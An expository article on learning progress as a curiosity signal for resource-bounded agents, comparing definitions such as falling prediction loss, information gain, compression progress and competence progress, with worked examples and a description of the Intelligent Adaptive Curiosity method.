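# Learning progress as a guide to attention, memory and exploration in agents with limited resources

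## Why does an agent with limited memory need a measure of its own learning?

Learning progress is how much an agent's model or skill improves over a period of learning. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program that plays video games, or a child. Machine learning researchers proposed in the early 1990s that an agent should track how fast its predictions improve and attend to whatever improves them most. Roboticists later used the idea as a model of curiosity.

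An agent needs such a guide because its resources are limited. A colour camera with a million pixels, running at thirty frames a second, produces about 90 megabytes of raw data a second, or nearly eight terabytes a day. Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, count input as one of a machine's basic resources, alongside energy and time. No machine can observe the whole world at once, so it has to choose what to attend to now and which observations to seek later. A machine that deletes everything it sees can only react to the present, and Steunebrink and colleagues consider storing everything infeasible.

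Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), told designers to keep an agent's entire raw history because "the data is holy". He estimated that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about the data rate of a film. Steunebrink and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, later answered that sensor resolution may grow faster than storage. Even with a complete archive, an agent would have to choose which parts to study, because its computation is limited too.

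The "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is always bigger than the agent. If it is right, even a larger machine faces this choice. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive the limit from the agent being part of its environment, and construct a setting in which any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) starts from the same premise, that a finite agent always has more to learn, so extra capacity should keep helping. Both papers propose ways to pose the problem, and neither measures how big the world is for a particular robot. They concern resource-bounded agents, whose memory, computation, time and observations are all limited.

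### The parts of the problem

An agent's world model is the part that predicts what the agent will observe, often given its own actions. For example, a robot's world model might predict that a push will slide a cup ten centimetres. Prediction error, or loss, measures how badly the world model predicted an observation. If the cup slides twelve centimetres, the prediction error is two centimetres.

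An agent's errors can come from reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which more data could remove, or from irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, which no amount of data removes. For example, an agent flipping a bent coin does not know at first how often it lands heads, but it can learn this from a few hundred flips. It still can't be sure of the next result, however many flips it has seen. In practice, the boundary between the two depends partly on the agent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view can make an orderly world as unpredictable as a random one.

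Many agents in this field use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to obtain a reward. The reward may come from the environment, such as the score in a video game. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own internal state, such as a point for every bad prediction. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan use a narrower definition. They call a motivation intrinsic if it is based on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information is about. This includes rewards for novelty, surprise and learning progress. They exclude hunger, even though it arises inside the body, because it is specifically about food.

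Finally, an agent needs a replay buffer, a store of past observations, to learn from an event more than once. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) improved a game-playing program that kept its last million experiences, each a record of a situation, an action and what followed. After every four new experiences, the program trained on 32 old ones drawn at random, so it used each experience eight times on average. It discarded some without ever training on them. Researchers now also use replay buffers to train language models, as in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

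### Three simple rules and a fourth

Suppose an agent can study a ticking clock, a television showing static, and an unfamiliar melody. It measures its prediction error on each, studies each for the same amount of time, and measures the errors again. An error of 1.0 means the agent does no better than blind guessing. Its error stays at 0.01 on the clock and 1.0 on the static, but falls from 0.8 to 0.5 on the melody.

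Three simple rules suggest themselves for deciding where to look: seek the familiar, seek the new, or seek the surprising. Oudeyer and Kaplan give a formula for each. Familiarity is a constant divided by the prediction error, and surprise is a constant times the error. Novelty is a constant times one minus the probability of the observation, so that rare events score high. With the constants set to 1, the rules that use error give these scores, the first two computed from the error before study:

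| Source | Error before | Error after | Familiarity | Surprise | Drop in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Melody | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An agent that seeks the familiar will choose the clock by a wide margin and keep choosing it. Taken to its extreme, this rule would lead the agent to a dark, silent room where every prediction comes true. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, defend the theory that living things minimise surprise against this "dark room" objection. They reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects, so sitting in the dark without food would be a very surprising state for an animal with an inborn aversion to starvation. This works for animals because evolution has supplied the expectations. Furutanpey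 and Dustdar (2026) observe in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* that an agent without built-in preferences lacks this protection, and that one well-known surprise-minimising program avoids collapse only because its designers confine it to unstable environments that keep producing disorder. Schwartenbeck and colleagues also derive a drive to explore. If an agent prefers no outcome to another, its best policy is to visit all of them equally often, but it would then spend as much time on the static as on the melody.

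The trouble with seeking novelty is that it depends on what the agent counts as the same thing. If the agent counts individual images, it will prefer static. A patch of only ten by ten black or white dots has about 10^30 possible patterns, so a pattern will probably never repeat, while the melody starts to lose its novelty at the second hearing. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes an exploration reward with a similar weakness. A television that flips among a few preset images would not distract the agent, but one that showed an infinite set of new images could hold its attention forever. If the agent instead counts sources, it divides its time evenly among them and wastes two thirds of it. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) makes the general point that when there are more possible objects than an agent can ever meet, novelty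 depends entirely on how the agent groups them.

An agent rewarded for surprise can be trapped by any endless source of unlearnable randomness, a failure known as the noisy TV problem. The agent cannot predict what a television showing random images will display next, and watching longer does not help, so the reward never runs out and the agent has no reason to leave. Burda and colleagues tested this with an agent trained to reach a goal in a maze of nine rooms. The agent typically succeeded when it was rewarded for prediction error as well as for reaching the goal, but never when it was rewarded for the goal alone. When they added a television to the maze and let the agent change the channel, learning slowed drastically, although in some runs the agent still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training.

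Seeking surprise works well as long as the agent can learn most of what surprises it. In the same study, agents that pursued only prediction error, in one version of the method, scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers build their games to reward players for seeking novelty.

The fourth rule scores each source by how much the agent's error drops, and it is the only one of the four that selects the melody. The clock scores zero because the agent already knows it, and the static scores zero because it contains nothing to learn. Subtracting the later error from the earlier one cancels any error that study doesn't reduce, so the agent doesn't need to know beforehand how noisy a source is, or whether the melody's remaining error of 0.5 is noise or structure it hasn't found yet. *Driven by Compression Progress* makes the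 same argument with one agent in the dark and another in front of a screen of white noise. Both are bored because neither can improve its model any further. When choosing which song to play next, Schmidhuber rejects both the one the listener has just heard ten times in a row and the one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar. The rule was also historically a response to the noisy TV problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the original formulation of artificial curiosity rewarded prediction error directly, and the first proposed solution was to reward errors that shrink over time.

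A simpler way to find the melody might be to seek errors of intermediate size, much as the psychologist Daniel Berlyne held that people like an intermediate level of novelty. A target of 0.8 would work here. But Oudeyer and Kaplan object that an engineer has to set the target by intuition, and that one setting may not suit every kind of observation. A garbled radio broadcast whose error stayed at 0.8 forever would also score as well as the melody. Oudeyer and Kaplan also caution that a drop in error must be measured between observations of the same kind. An agent that turned from the static to the clock would see its error fall from 1.0 to 0.01 without having learned anything.

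A drop in error is also harder to measure in practice than in a table. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares agents on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The paper reports the world model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps. Guessing one half for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07. The agent that sought surprise did no better, finishing at 7.11. An agent that sought rarely visited cells finished at 5.59, and one that wandered at random at 2.35. The agent rewarded for the drop in error after a single training step finished at 2.94, far better than the surprise seeker but worse than random wandering. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in so short a measurement, though random wandering is also a strong competitor on a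 grid without obstacles. Their own agent, which learned to estimate the irreducible part of the error and sought only the error above that estimate, reached 1.86. The case for the fourth rule therefore depends heavily on how the agent estimates its progress.

### What the signal can decide

An agent can use a measure of its own learning to make three decisions. The first is what to observe next, such as whether to turn its microphone to the melody or its camera to the static. The second is which recordings in its buffer to train on. The agent learns nothing from them until it uses computation to train on them, and an hour of training on recorded static is as wasted as an hour of watching it on the screen. The third is what to keep when the buffer is full.

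Schaul and colleagues distinguish choosing which experiences to store from choosing which to train on, and worked on the second. They name expected learning progress as an ideal criterion for that choice and illustrate its value with a toy problem. An agent must take the right action many times in a row to earn a reward, and one wrong action ends the attempt. With two actions and sixteen steps, a random player succeeds about once in 65,000 attempts, so useful memories are rare. An agent that always replayed the memory that would most reduce its overall error learned exponentially faster than one that drew memories at random. That agent needed an oracle, because nobody can know the reduction before making the update. For practical use, Schaul and colleagues chose memories by the size of the surprise instead. They acknowledge that this misleads when some experiences are unlearnable, and suggest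 that the change in surprise since the last replay may then work better, though it brought no gain in preliminary tests on nearly deterministic games.

The three decisions differ in how easily the agent can repair a mistake. It can turn away from static after watching it for an hour, and it can return to a recording it has neglected, but it can't recover one it has deleted. Schaul and colleagues therefore expect that a rule for erasing memories would need to protect variety more strongly than a rule for replaying them. The decisions may also happen at different times. For example, Steunebrink and colleagues schedule exploration for when someone can supervise the machine, and processing stored events for when nobody can.

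In all three decisions the agent relies on a measure of its own learning. Its world model predicts events in the world, such as the next note being a G. The figure of 0.3 measures how much its predictions of this melody have improved, and in that sense the signal is meta-level. It can't be measured from the melody alone, since a musician who knows the tune by heart would score zero on the same recording, and so will the agent once it has learned all it can. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accordingly treat interest as a relation between an object and the present state of whoever is learning from it. To obtain the number, the agent has to use some of its limited memory to record its past errors, and it has to spend time on the clock and the static before it can find out that it has nothing to learn from them.

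## How is learning progress defined?

The drop of 0.3 on the melody is the earlier error minus the later one. Schmidhuber based a reward on this difference in 1991, a year after he had proposed rewarding the error itself. Researchers have since defined learning progress as a fall in prediction loss, a rise in success rate, a change in beliefs, or a reduction in bits. These definitions can give different results even for a single coin toss.

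### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, starts from his system of the year before, in which a controller chose the actions and earned a reward whenever the world model's prediction was wrong. As the model trained on the situations it had handled badly, its errors shrank, and the controller became "bored" and went elsewhere. *Driven by Compression Progress* later noted that the system would work only if the predictor improved wherever its error was high, and called this hidden assumption optimistic.

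That assumption fails for static, which is the noisy TV problem again. Schmidhuber also saw that some regularities are easier to learn than others, and that an agent that wants to start with the easy ones can't identify them by the size of its error. In both cases the agent has to estimate what further learning would achieve.

The 1991 system did this with a confidence module, a second network that learned to predict how large the world model's error would be in each situation. At every step the controller acted, the world model trained on the result, and the confidence module trained on the size of the world model's mistake. In the version where the module predicts an error, the reward is:

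reward = expected error before the update − expected error after the update

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, then passed credit back to the actions that had led to the reward. Suppose the module's expected error on the melody falls from 0.80 to 0.78 after one more bar. The controller receives a reward of 0.02. On the static, the expected error fluctuates around 1.0, and the small gains and losses roughly cancel.

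One weakness of this design is that the confidence module is also learning, so its own mistakes affect the reward. If it began by expecting an error of 2.0 on the static, the controller would receive a total reward of about 1.0 while the module corrected itself, although the world model had learned nothing. Schmidhuber also sketched a version that doesn't use the error, in which a network predicts how each update will change the world model's output. Updates on static raise the output about as often as they lower it, so the average change is close to zero.

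Schmidhuber tested the idea in a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. He scored the world model only on the deterministic reactions, the part it could learn, and compared the curious agent only with random search. The model's error fell up to ten times faster with the curious agent, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve.

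### Falling loss and rising success

The simplest general definition keeps the subtraction and drops the confidence module. If L(M, D) is the average loss of a model M on some data D, then:

learning progress = L(old M, D) − L(new M, D)

Measured learning progress depends on the choice of loss. Suppose a weather model raises its forecast of rain from 60% to 90%, and it rains. A loss that only records whether the model correctly predicted rain or no rain shows no progress, since both forecasts put rain above 50%. The log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome, falls from 0.51 to 0.11.

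It also depends on D. If D is the data the model has just trained on, the model can lower its loss by memorising it. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, raises this objection to measures based on error alone, since a model that stores its entire history can have zero error on it without having found any regularity.

Competence progress applies the same subtraction to what an agent can do:

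competence progress = recent success rate on a goal − earlier success rate on the same goal

If a robot grasps a cup in two of its first ten attempts and six of the next ten, its competence progress is 0.4. Oudeyer and Kaplan's classification of motivations, summarised in *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, places this measure in a different family from prediction-based ones because it concerns the agent's ability rather than its knowledge. A robot that drops the cup every time can predict this with perfect accuracy, so it can have no prediction error and still be unable to grasp the cup.

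*Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* distinguishes models that make an agent most motivated when its chance of success is low from models that make it most motivated when that chance is rising. Like rewarding prediction error, the first approach can keep an agent pursuing an impossible goal, because the chance of success stays low. The second rewards improvement in a skill, much as Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal rewarded improvement in prediction.

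Schmidhuber uses juggling, which he took up after the age of 25, as an example of a skill. At first he could keep three balls in the air for about a second, then two seconds, then four, and he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. In *Driven by Compression Progress* he explains the grin as a reward for producing a stream of sensations with regularities that were new to him. A simpler explanation, based on competence progress, is that he grinned because he was getting better at juggling. We can't tell from the anecdote which explanation is right, because his predictions and his skill were presumably improving together.

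### Information gain

An agent that holds explicit beliefs can measure how far an observation moves them. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who assigns a probability P(M) to each model M of the world. After the data D arrive, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a posterior, P(M|D). Information gain, which they call Bayesian surprise, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

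information gain = Σ P(M|D) log [P(M|D) / P(M)]

The sum is over all the models, and it becomes an integral when they form a continuous range. The formula averages the logarithm of the factor by which belief in each model has changed, using the new beliefs as weights. The result is zero if no beliefs have changed. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow" when the logarithms are to base 2. One wow is the amount for a single model when belief in it doubles.

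Rewarding information gain differs from rewarding improbable events. Suppose an observer wonders whether a coin is fair or bent, and the coin lands on its edge. If that is equally unlikely for both kinds of coin, the observer learns nothing about which kind it is, and the information gain is zero. Itti and Baldi similarly note that outlier detectors can flag data that are very improbable under every hypothesis but don't help to choose between them. Likewise, a stream of randomly coloured pixels keeps triggering detectors of colour and motion but soon stops changing the observer's beliefs.

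To test the measure, researchers recorded 10,192 shifts of gaze from eight people watching video clips. About 72% of the shifts went to places that the researchers' program rated as more surprising than average. Among shifts to places that all four viewers of a clip chose, the figure was 84%. The measure predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best of the six measures compared. But the program computed surprise from simple models of small image patches, not from the viewers' own beliefs, so the result doesn't show that people looked where they learned most.

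*Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) had earlier used information gain as a reward. The agent counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and uses the relative frequencies as probability estimates. Its reward is how much each new observation changes these estimates. Storck and colleagues proposed measuring the change by absolute differences, by the difference in entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are), or by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

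The 1995 formula for this reward compares the agent's successive estimates of what will happen next, not its beliefs about models, although Schmidhuber later described the reward as the divergence between the agent's prior and posterior. An agent can considerably revise its beliefs about which models are plausible while barely changing its prediction for the next event.

In one test world, with ten states and ten actions, nine of the states were completely predictable. In the tenth, every action led to any of the ten states with equal probability. That state would be a noisy TV for an agent that sought prediction error. For the entropy-based agent, it was the state with the most left to learn, because the task was to estimate the probabilities, and the estimates improve with more visits. After 1,024 actions, the total error in the entropy-based agent's estimates was 67.7, against 3.0 for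 an agent that acted at random. Its error fell below the random agent's somewhere between 8,192 and 16,384 actions, and after 262,144 it was 0.35 against 1.07. In a larger world with 100 states, the entropy-based agent reached a demanding accuracy target in 26 million actions, while random exploration needed 1.6 billion.

Absolute differences between successive estimates shrink in proportion to one over the number of visits, but the divergence between those estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square of that number once the agent has seen every possible outcome. By a hundred visits, this gap could make an agent that uses the divergence lose interest much sooner. Storck and colleagues had expected the choice among their measures to make little difference, because they thought each would shrink in proportion to one over the number of visits.

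### Bits saved

By 2007 Schmidhuber had restated his principle in terms of data compression. A predictor can serve as a compressor because a good code gives short descriptions to likely events. An event that the model expects with probability 1/2 takes one bit to record, and an event with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A better predictor therefore needs fewer bits to record the same history. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the example of falling apples, where a law of acceleration that applies to all of them greatly shortens the record of how each one fell.

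The appendix to *Driven by Compression Progress* turns this into formulas. Let h be the agent's history of observations, actions and rewards, and let p be a program that reproduces h exactly. The basic performance measure is the length of the program in bits:

C(p, h) = l(p)

A shorter encoding of the history is better. In practice, its length has two parts, which Schmidhuber's 2010 paper describes as the bits that specify the predictor and the bits that record where the history deviated from the predictor's output. Counting both parts means an agent can't shorten the total by memorising. A model that stores the whole history leaves no deviations to record, but the stored history takes up space inside the model instead.

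The intrinsic reward at time t + 1 is the number of bits that the agent saves by switching from its old program to its new one:

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h(≤t + 1)) − C(p(t + 1), h(≤t + 1))

Here h(≤t + 1) means everything up to and including the newest observation. Suppose a recording takes 100 bits under the old model. The new model reduces this to 60 bits, but its own description is 10 bits longer, so the compression progress is 30 bits. Ignoring the model's size would give 40 bits.

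Both terms in the formula must use the same history. Suppose the agent has just heard a burst of static that takes 20 bits to encode under either model. The history including the static takes 120 bits under the old model and 90 under the new one, so the progress is again 30 bits. If the agent compared the old model on the history before the static with the new model on the longer history, it would compare 100 bits with 90 and measure only 10 bits of progress, because the static would be counted only for the new model.

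An agent that seeks reward has more reason to exploit the opposite mistake, which is to count progress when the model hasn't improved. Suppose an agent watches 100 frames of static, which take one bit each to encode, and then 100 black frames, which take almost none. Its average falls from 1 bit per frame to about 0.5, although its model hasn't changed. It could earn more reward this way by alternating between static and black frames. Testing the earlier and later models on all 200 frames correctly gives zero progress.

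The same-data rule also makes the total reward easy to interpret. Over a lifetime, the rewards add up to the number of bits needed to encode the initial model and each observation when the agent first encountered it, minus the number needed to encode the final model and, using that model, the complete history. Noise cancels out of this difference, just as it does when the agent subtracts errors.

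The rule requires the agent to keep old data and re-examine it, which is one reason Schmidhuber advises storing everything. In his 2008 scheme, the compressor runs alongside the controller. It measures the old program on the stored history, tries to improve it, measures the new program on the same history, and only then issues a reward. Each measurement may take many time steps, so the reward can arrive long after the action that led to it. The 2010 paper acknowledges that practical systems had examined only parts of the history, because checking all of it takes more computation as the history grows.

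### The price of running time

A program can be very short and too slow to use. *Driven by Compression Progress* therefore offers a second performance measure, which adds the logarithm of the time τ that the program takes to reproduce the history:

C(p, h) = l(p) + log τ(p, h)

With logarithms to base 2, saving one bit counts as much as halving the running time. In the earlier case, if the new model takes 1,024 times as long to run as the old one, the penalty is 10 bits, and progress falls from 30 bits to 20. If it took about a billion times as long, progress would fall to zero.

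Schmidhuber justifies the logarithm with theoretical results on the best way to search for programs, but it penalizes slow computation too lightly for a robot. A model that once took a second and now takes 17 minutes is useless for catching a ball, even if the change still counts as progress under the formula. For practical use, Schmidhuber instead proposes that the compressor must keep up with incoming data using a constant number of instructions per second, and that learning must improve it within that limit.

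Neither version accounts for the time it takes to find the new program. An agent that discovers a regularity in a second receives the same reward as one that discovers it after a year of computation. The time term includes only the time it takes to use the program once it has been found.

### One toss of a coin

Suppose an agent finds a fair coin but considers every possible bias equally likely, from never landing heads to always landing heads. It tosses the coin once and sees heads.

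Let θ be the coin's probability of landing heads. The agent's prior density is 1 for every θ between 0 and 1, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2, the average of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by θ and divides by 1/2, which makes the posterior density 2θ. The information gain is:

∫₀¹ 2θ ln(2θ) dθ = ln 2 + ∫₀¹ 2θ ln θ dθ = ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives an identity that yields the same information gain. The surprise of an observation, defined as minus the logarithm of its probability, equals the information gain plus the surprise that remains on average under the updated beliefs. For this toss, the surprise is 0.693 nats, of which 0.193 is information gain and 0.5 is remaining surprise.

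Now take the agent's log loss on the next toss. Before it saw anything, it gave heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, so its loss would have been ln 2, or 0.693 nats, either way. After one head its probability for heads is the average of θ under the posterior, which is 2/3. But the coin is fair, so heads and tails remain equally likely, and the expected loss is:

−½ ln(2/3) − ½ ln(1/3) ≈ 0.752 nats

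The expected loss has risen by about 0.059 nats. The agent has made progress under one definition but got worse under the other.

The test data matter here too. On the toss the agent has already seen, its loss falls from 0.693 to 0.405, a gain of 0.288. The agent also expects to do better on the next toss, because its expected loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.637 if heads had a probability of 2/3. Only an observer who knows that the coin is fair can tell that this probability is wrong and that the expected loss on the next toss rises.

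The fall that the agent expects, about 0.057 nats, equals the divergence between its old and new predictions for the next toss. The information gain, which compares beliefs about models instead of predictions, is more than three times as large, at 0.193 nats. Storck and colleagues' agent would receive no reward for this toss, because it has no earlier count to compare with.

Compression progress gives yet another answer. The new prediction saves about 0.42 bits in encoding the one toss in the history. If specifying a probability of 2/3 takes even one more bit than specifying 1/2, the model and the toss together take more bits to describe than before.

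All of these figures are correct. The agent's first prediction for a single toss happened to be perfect, because the average of all the biases is one half, so its expected loss could only go up. But it still had plenty to learn about the coin. Before the first toss, it would have put the chance of 100 heads in a row at 1 in 101, whereas someone who knew the coin was fair would put it at about 1 in 10^30. After 1,000 tosses that split evenly, the agent's prediction for the next toss is back at exactly one half, so a single-toss loss shows no progress since the start, even though the agent has gained about 2.7 nats of information. A loss measured on predictions of long sequences would have shown the improvement.

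### What the definitions leave out

Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare these measures and conclude that none fully contains another. Information gain usually leaves out the length of the model's description, so an agent can gain information without compressing anything. A fall in loss also leaves out model size, and it can be measured with any loss function, including ones unrelated to compression. The table extends their comparison to running time and to competence progress, which they treat together with learning progress.

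| Definition | Includes model size? | Includes running time? | What the designer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss | No | No | Loss function and test data |
| Information gain | Usually not | No | Possible models and prior beliefs |
| Compression progress | Yes | Only with the logarithmic term | Compressor and the language that describes it |
| Competence progress | No | No | Goals and the test of success |

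In modern practice, loss and compression are often closer than this suggests. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that language models and world models are mostly trained to minimize log loss, which in base 2 is the number of bits needed to encode the data. If a neural network stays the same size during training, and the agent counts the network's description as a fixed number of bits, compression progress equals the fall in total log loss on a given history. The two differ when the agent adds parts to its network or must count the extra bits needed to store its weights more precisely.

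The range of models an agent can consider can matter more than the formula it uses to measure progress. *Driven by Compression Progress* uses the digits of π as an example. A simple statistical learner that looks at a window of recent digits can't beat guessing, so it would make no progress and lose interest, as it would with static. But a short program can compute every digit, so an agent that can search through programs might find a way to compress the same data enormously. In theory, the limit for any compressor is the Kolmogorov complexity of the history, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute that length, so an agent measures its progress relative to what its own compressor can discover.

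The number of saved bits also doesn't measure how useful the learning was. An agent that obtains the key to an encrypted recording may be able to compress it greatly without learning anything else of use. Under every definition in the table, the agent can measure progress only after it has learned. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore reserve the word "interestingness" for expected future compression progress.

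### New data and new learning

An agent can make its record of the world more compressible by finding new data that fit well with the old, or by thinking harder about data it already has. *Coherence Progress*, by Schaul, Pape and colleagues, separates these two sources of progress.

The definition starts from the difference between fixed and adaptive compressors. A fixed compressor, such as gzip, starts from the same settings each time. It can find repetition within a file but keeps nothing between runs. An adaptive compressor changes its settings, w, with experience. It may learn from one English text that "happ" is often followed by "y", and then save bits on the first "happy" in the next text.

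The learner's part of the progress is the saving from new settings on unchanged data x:

learning progress = length of x under the old w − length of x under the new w

This measure needs no new observations, and Schaul and colleagues liken it to thinking through past experience. Like the 2008 reward, it compares the old and new compressors on the same history. A fixed compressor scores zero because its old and new versions are identical.

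For the data's part they hold the compressor fixed and ask how well the observations belong together. If l(a) is the compressed length of a, the similarity of two sets of observations is the number of bits that the agent saves by compressing them together:

s(a, b) = l(a) + l(b) − l(a and b together)

The coherence of a history is the average similarity between its two parts, taken over all the ways of dividing it in two. Coherence progress is the amount by which this average rises when a new observation arrives. Random and blank observations both score close to zero, because a random observation shares no information with the rest of the history and a blank one contains almost none.

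Repeating an observation yields high coherence progress at first, then less each time. If every observation is the same incompressible string of 1,000 bits, the second copy yields 500 bits of progress, the third 250 and the fourth 125. In general, adding a copy to t existing copies yields 1,000/2^t bits.

Schaul and colleagues tried the measure on Wikipedia articles about animals. Starting from the article on humans, a program repeatedly added whichever article raised coherence most. It chose the chimpanzee first, followed by the hippopotamus, the jaguar and the leopard. It never chose an empty article, a scrambled one or a repeat. In another test, the history consisted of articles about films, and further film articles scored higher than animal articles. Once the history included a few animal articles, the two kinds scored about the same. Schaul and colleagues consider the scores arguably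 comparable to human judgements, but they didn't test this with people.

Coherence progress and learning progress can't be added into a single total, because the first is a change in average similarity and the second is a direct reduction in length. They are useful separately because they draw on different resources. Learning mainly takes computation, while new observations may require money or time, or wear down a robot's motors. An agent can put off a demanding experiment while training on its existing records still produces learning progress. Once that progress stops, an observation that connects with many of those records may be worth making.

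## How can an agent estimate learning progress from its own errors?

Testing an old and a new model on an agent's whole history soon requires too much computation. A robot that acts once a second has about three million experiences after 34 days. Comparing two models on all of them takes about six million predictions, and the robot would have to repeat the comparison after every action.

Keeping a running record of errors takes less computation. The robot predicts the result of each action anyway, so it only has to subtract the prediction from what happened and store the difference. If its recent errors are smaller than its earlier ones, it counts the decrease as learning progress. The robot makes each prediction before it sees the outcome, so it can't lower an error by memorising the answer. But the earlier and later errors come from different data, which breaks the rule that an agent should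 compare its models on the same history.

### False gains from changing activity

Suppose a robot's average error is 0.8 when it tries to grip objects and 0.1 when it turns its head, which it mastered long ago. If it switches from gripping to turning its head, its recorded error falls by 0.7, even though it has learned nothing. Practice at gripping might lower the gripping error only from 0.8 to 0.75, one fourteenth as much.

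Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) warn in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that the rewards for such switches can exceed the rewards for real improvement, so the robot concentrates on switching activities instead of learning any of them. Researchers had previously tested this measure of progress only on robots with a single kind of activity, such as moving the head to predict the position of bright points.

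In a related failure, the agent alternates between hard and easy situations, so its error keeps rising and falling. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, give the example of a mobile robot that bumps into walls at random, where it can't predict the bounce, and then stops to look at the wall, where nothing changes. Its error falls each time it stops, which looks like progress. Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, describe a robot that keeps opening and closing its eyes in front of a television showing static.

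Whether an agent gains from alternating depends on how it treats rising errors. In the gripping example, it loses 0.7 by going back to gripping and gains 0.7 at the next switch to head-turning, so an agent that adds up its gains and losses has a net gain of zero over a full cycle. Alternating produces a net gain only if the agent ignores the losses or gives them less weight. An agent that looks just one step ahead has a different problem. Its past average is already fixed when it chooses an action, so the action with the largest expected drop in error is the one with the lowest expected error. Such an agent would tend to stay in front of the wall, like one that seeks the familiar.

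Oudeyer and Kaplan predict the alternation failure from their example but don't report a run in which it happened. Bliek (2013), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents*, tested the same kind of progress measure on a simulated camera that moved over a still picture for 5,000 steps. The camera explored widely and did not get stuck alternating. Bliek attributes this to the test being simple, with no unlearnable parts, and expects that alternation could still appear in more complex settings.

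In both cases, the robot should compare its errors in similar situations. When it stops in front of the wall, it should compare its error with the one it made the last time it stood there, not with the one from the bump a moment ago. But a robot doesn't start with a list of activities. It has only a stream of sensor readings and motor commands, and must work out which moments are similar enough to compare.

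Schmidhuber's 1991 system avoided this difficulty by comparing the expected error in a situation before and after a single update. Oudeyer and colleagues object that a real robot never gets exactly the same readings twice, and that a single update is sensitive to chance. The method also fails if the predictor memorises, because the method would then record a large gain after one update on a frame of static.

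### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer and Kaplan's solution, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), divides the robot's experience into regions and measures progress separately in each. The robot stores every experience as an example that pairs its sensor readings and the motor settings it chose with the sensor readings that followed.

At first, all the examples belong to one region. When a region reaches a maximum number of examples, which Oudeyer and colleagues set at 250, the robot splits it in two. It does this by choosing one sensor or motor value and a cut-off, and putting the examples below the cut-off in one group and those above it in the other. It looks for the cut that minimises:

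n₁ × (variance of outcomes in group 1) + n₂ × (variance of outcomes in group 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples in the two groups. The rule tends to separate situations that lead to different results. Suppose a robot has four examples, two with a low sound and two with a high one. A toy was 4 and 6 metres away after the low sounds, and 0 metres away after both high sounds. Cutting between low and high sounds gives variances of 1 and 0, for a total of 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2. If a cut on wheel speed instead grouped 4 with 0 and 6 with 0, the variances would be 4 and 9, for a total of 2 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 26, so the robot would cut on sound.

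Each region has its own predictor, called an expert, which learns only from the examples in that region. Because the experts are separate, learning about one activity does not overwrite what the robot knows about another. Oudeyer and colleagues' experiments used nearest-neighbour experts, which find the stored example most similar to the current situation and predict the same outcome.

After each action, the robot adds the expert's squared error to a list that holds only errors from that region. When the robot switches from gripping to head-turning, it compares its new error of 0.1 with earlier head-turning errors, so it no longer measures a false gain of 0.7.

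The robot then calculates progress from the list by comparing two averages:

learning progress = mean error τ visits ago − mean error now

Each mean covers the latest θ + 1 errors at the time it is taken. The window τ is usually 15 and the smoothing parameter θ is usually 25, so the current mean covers the 26 most recent errors and the earlier mean covers the 26 errors ending 15 visits before. Eleven of these 41 errors appear in both means and cancel out. Progress is therefore the sum of the oldest 15 errors minus the sum of the newest 15, divided by 26.

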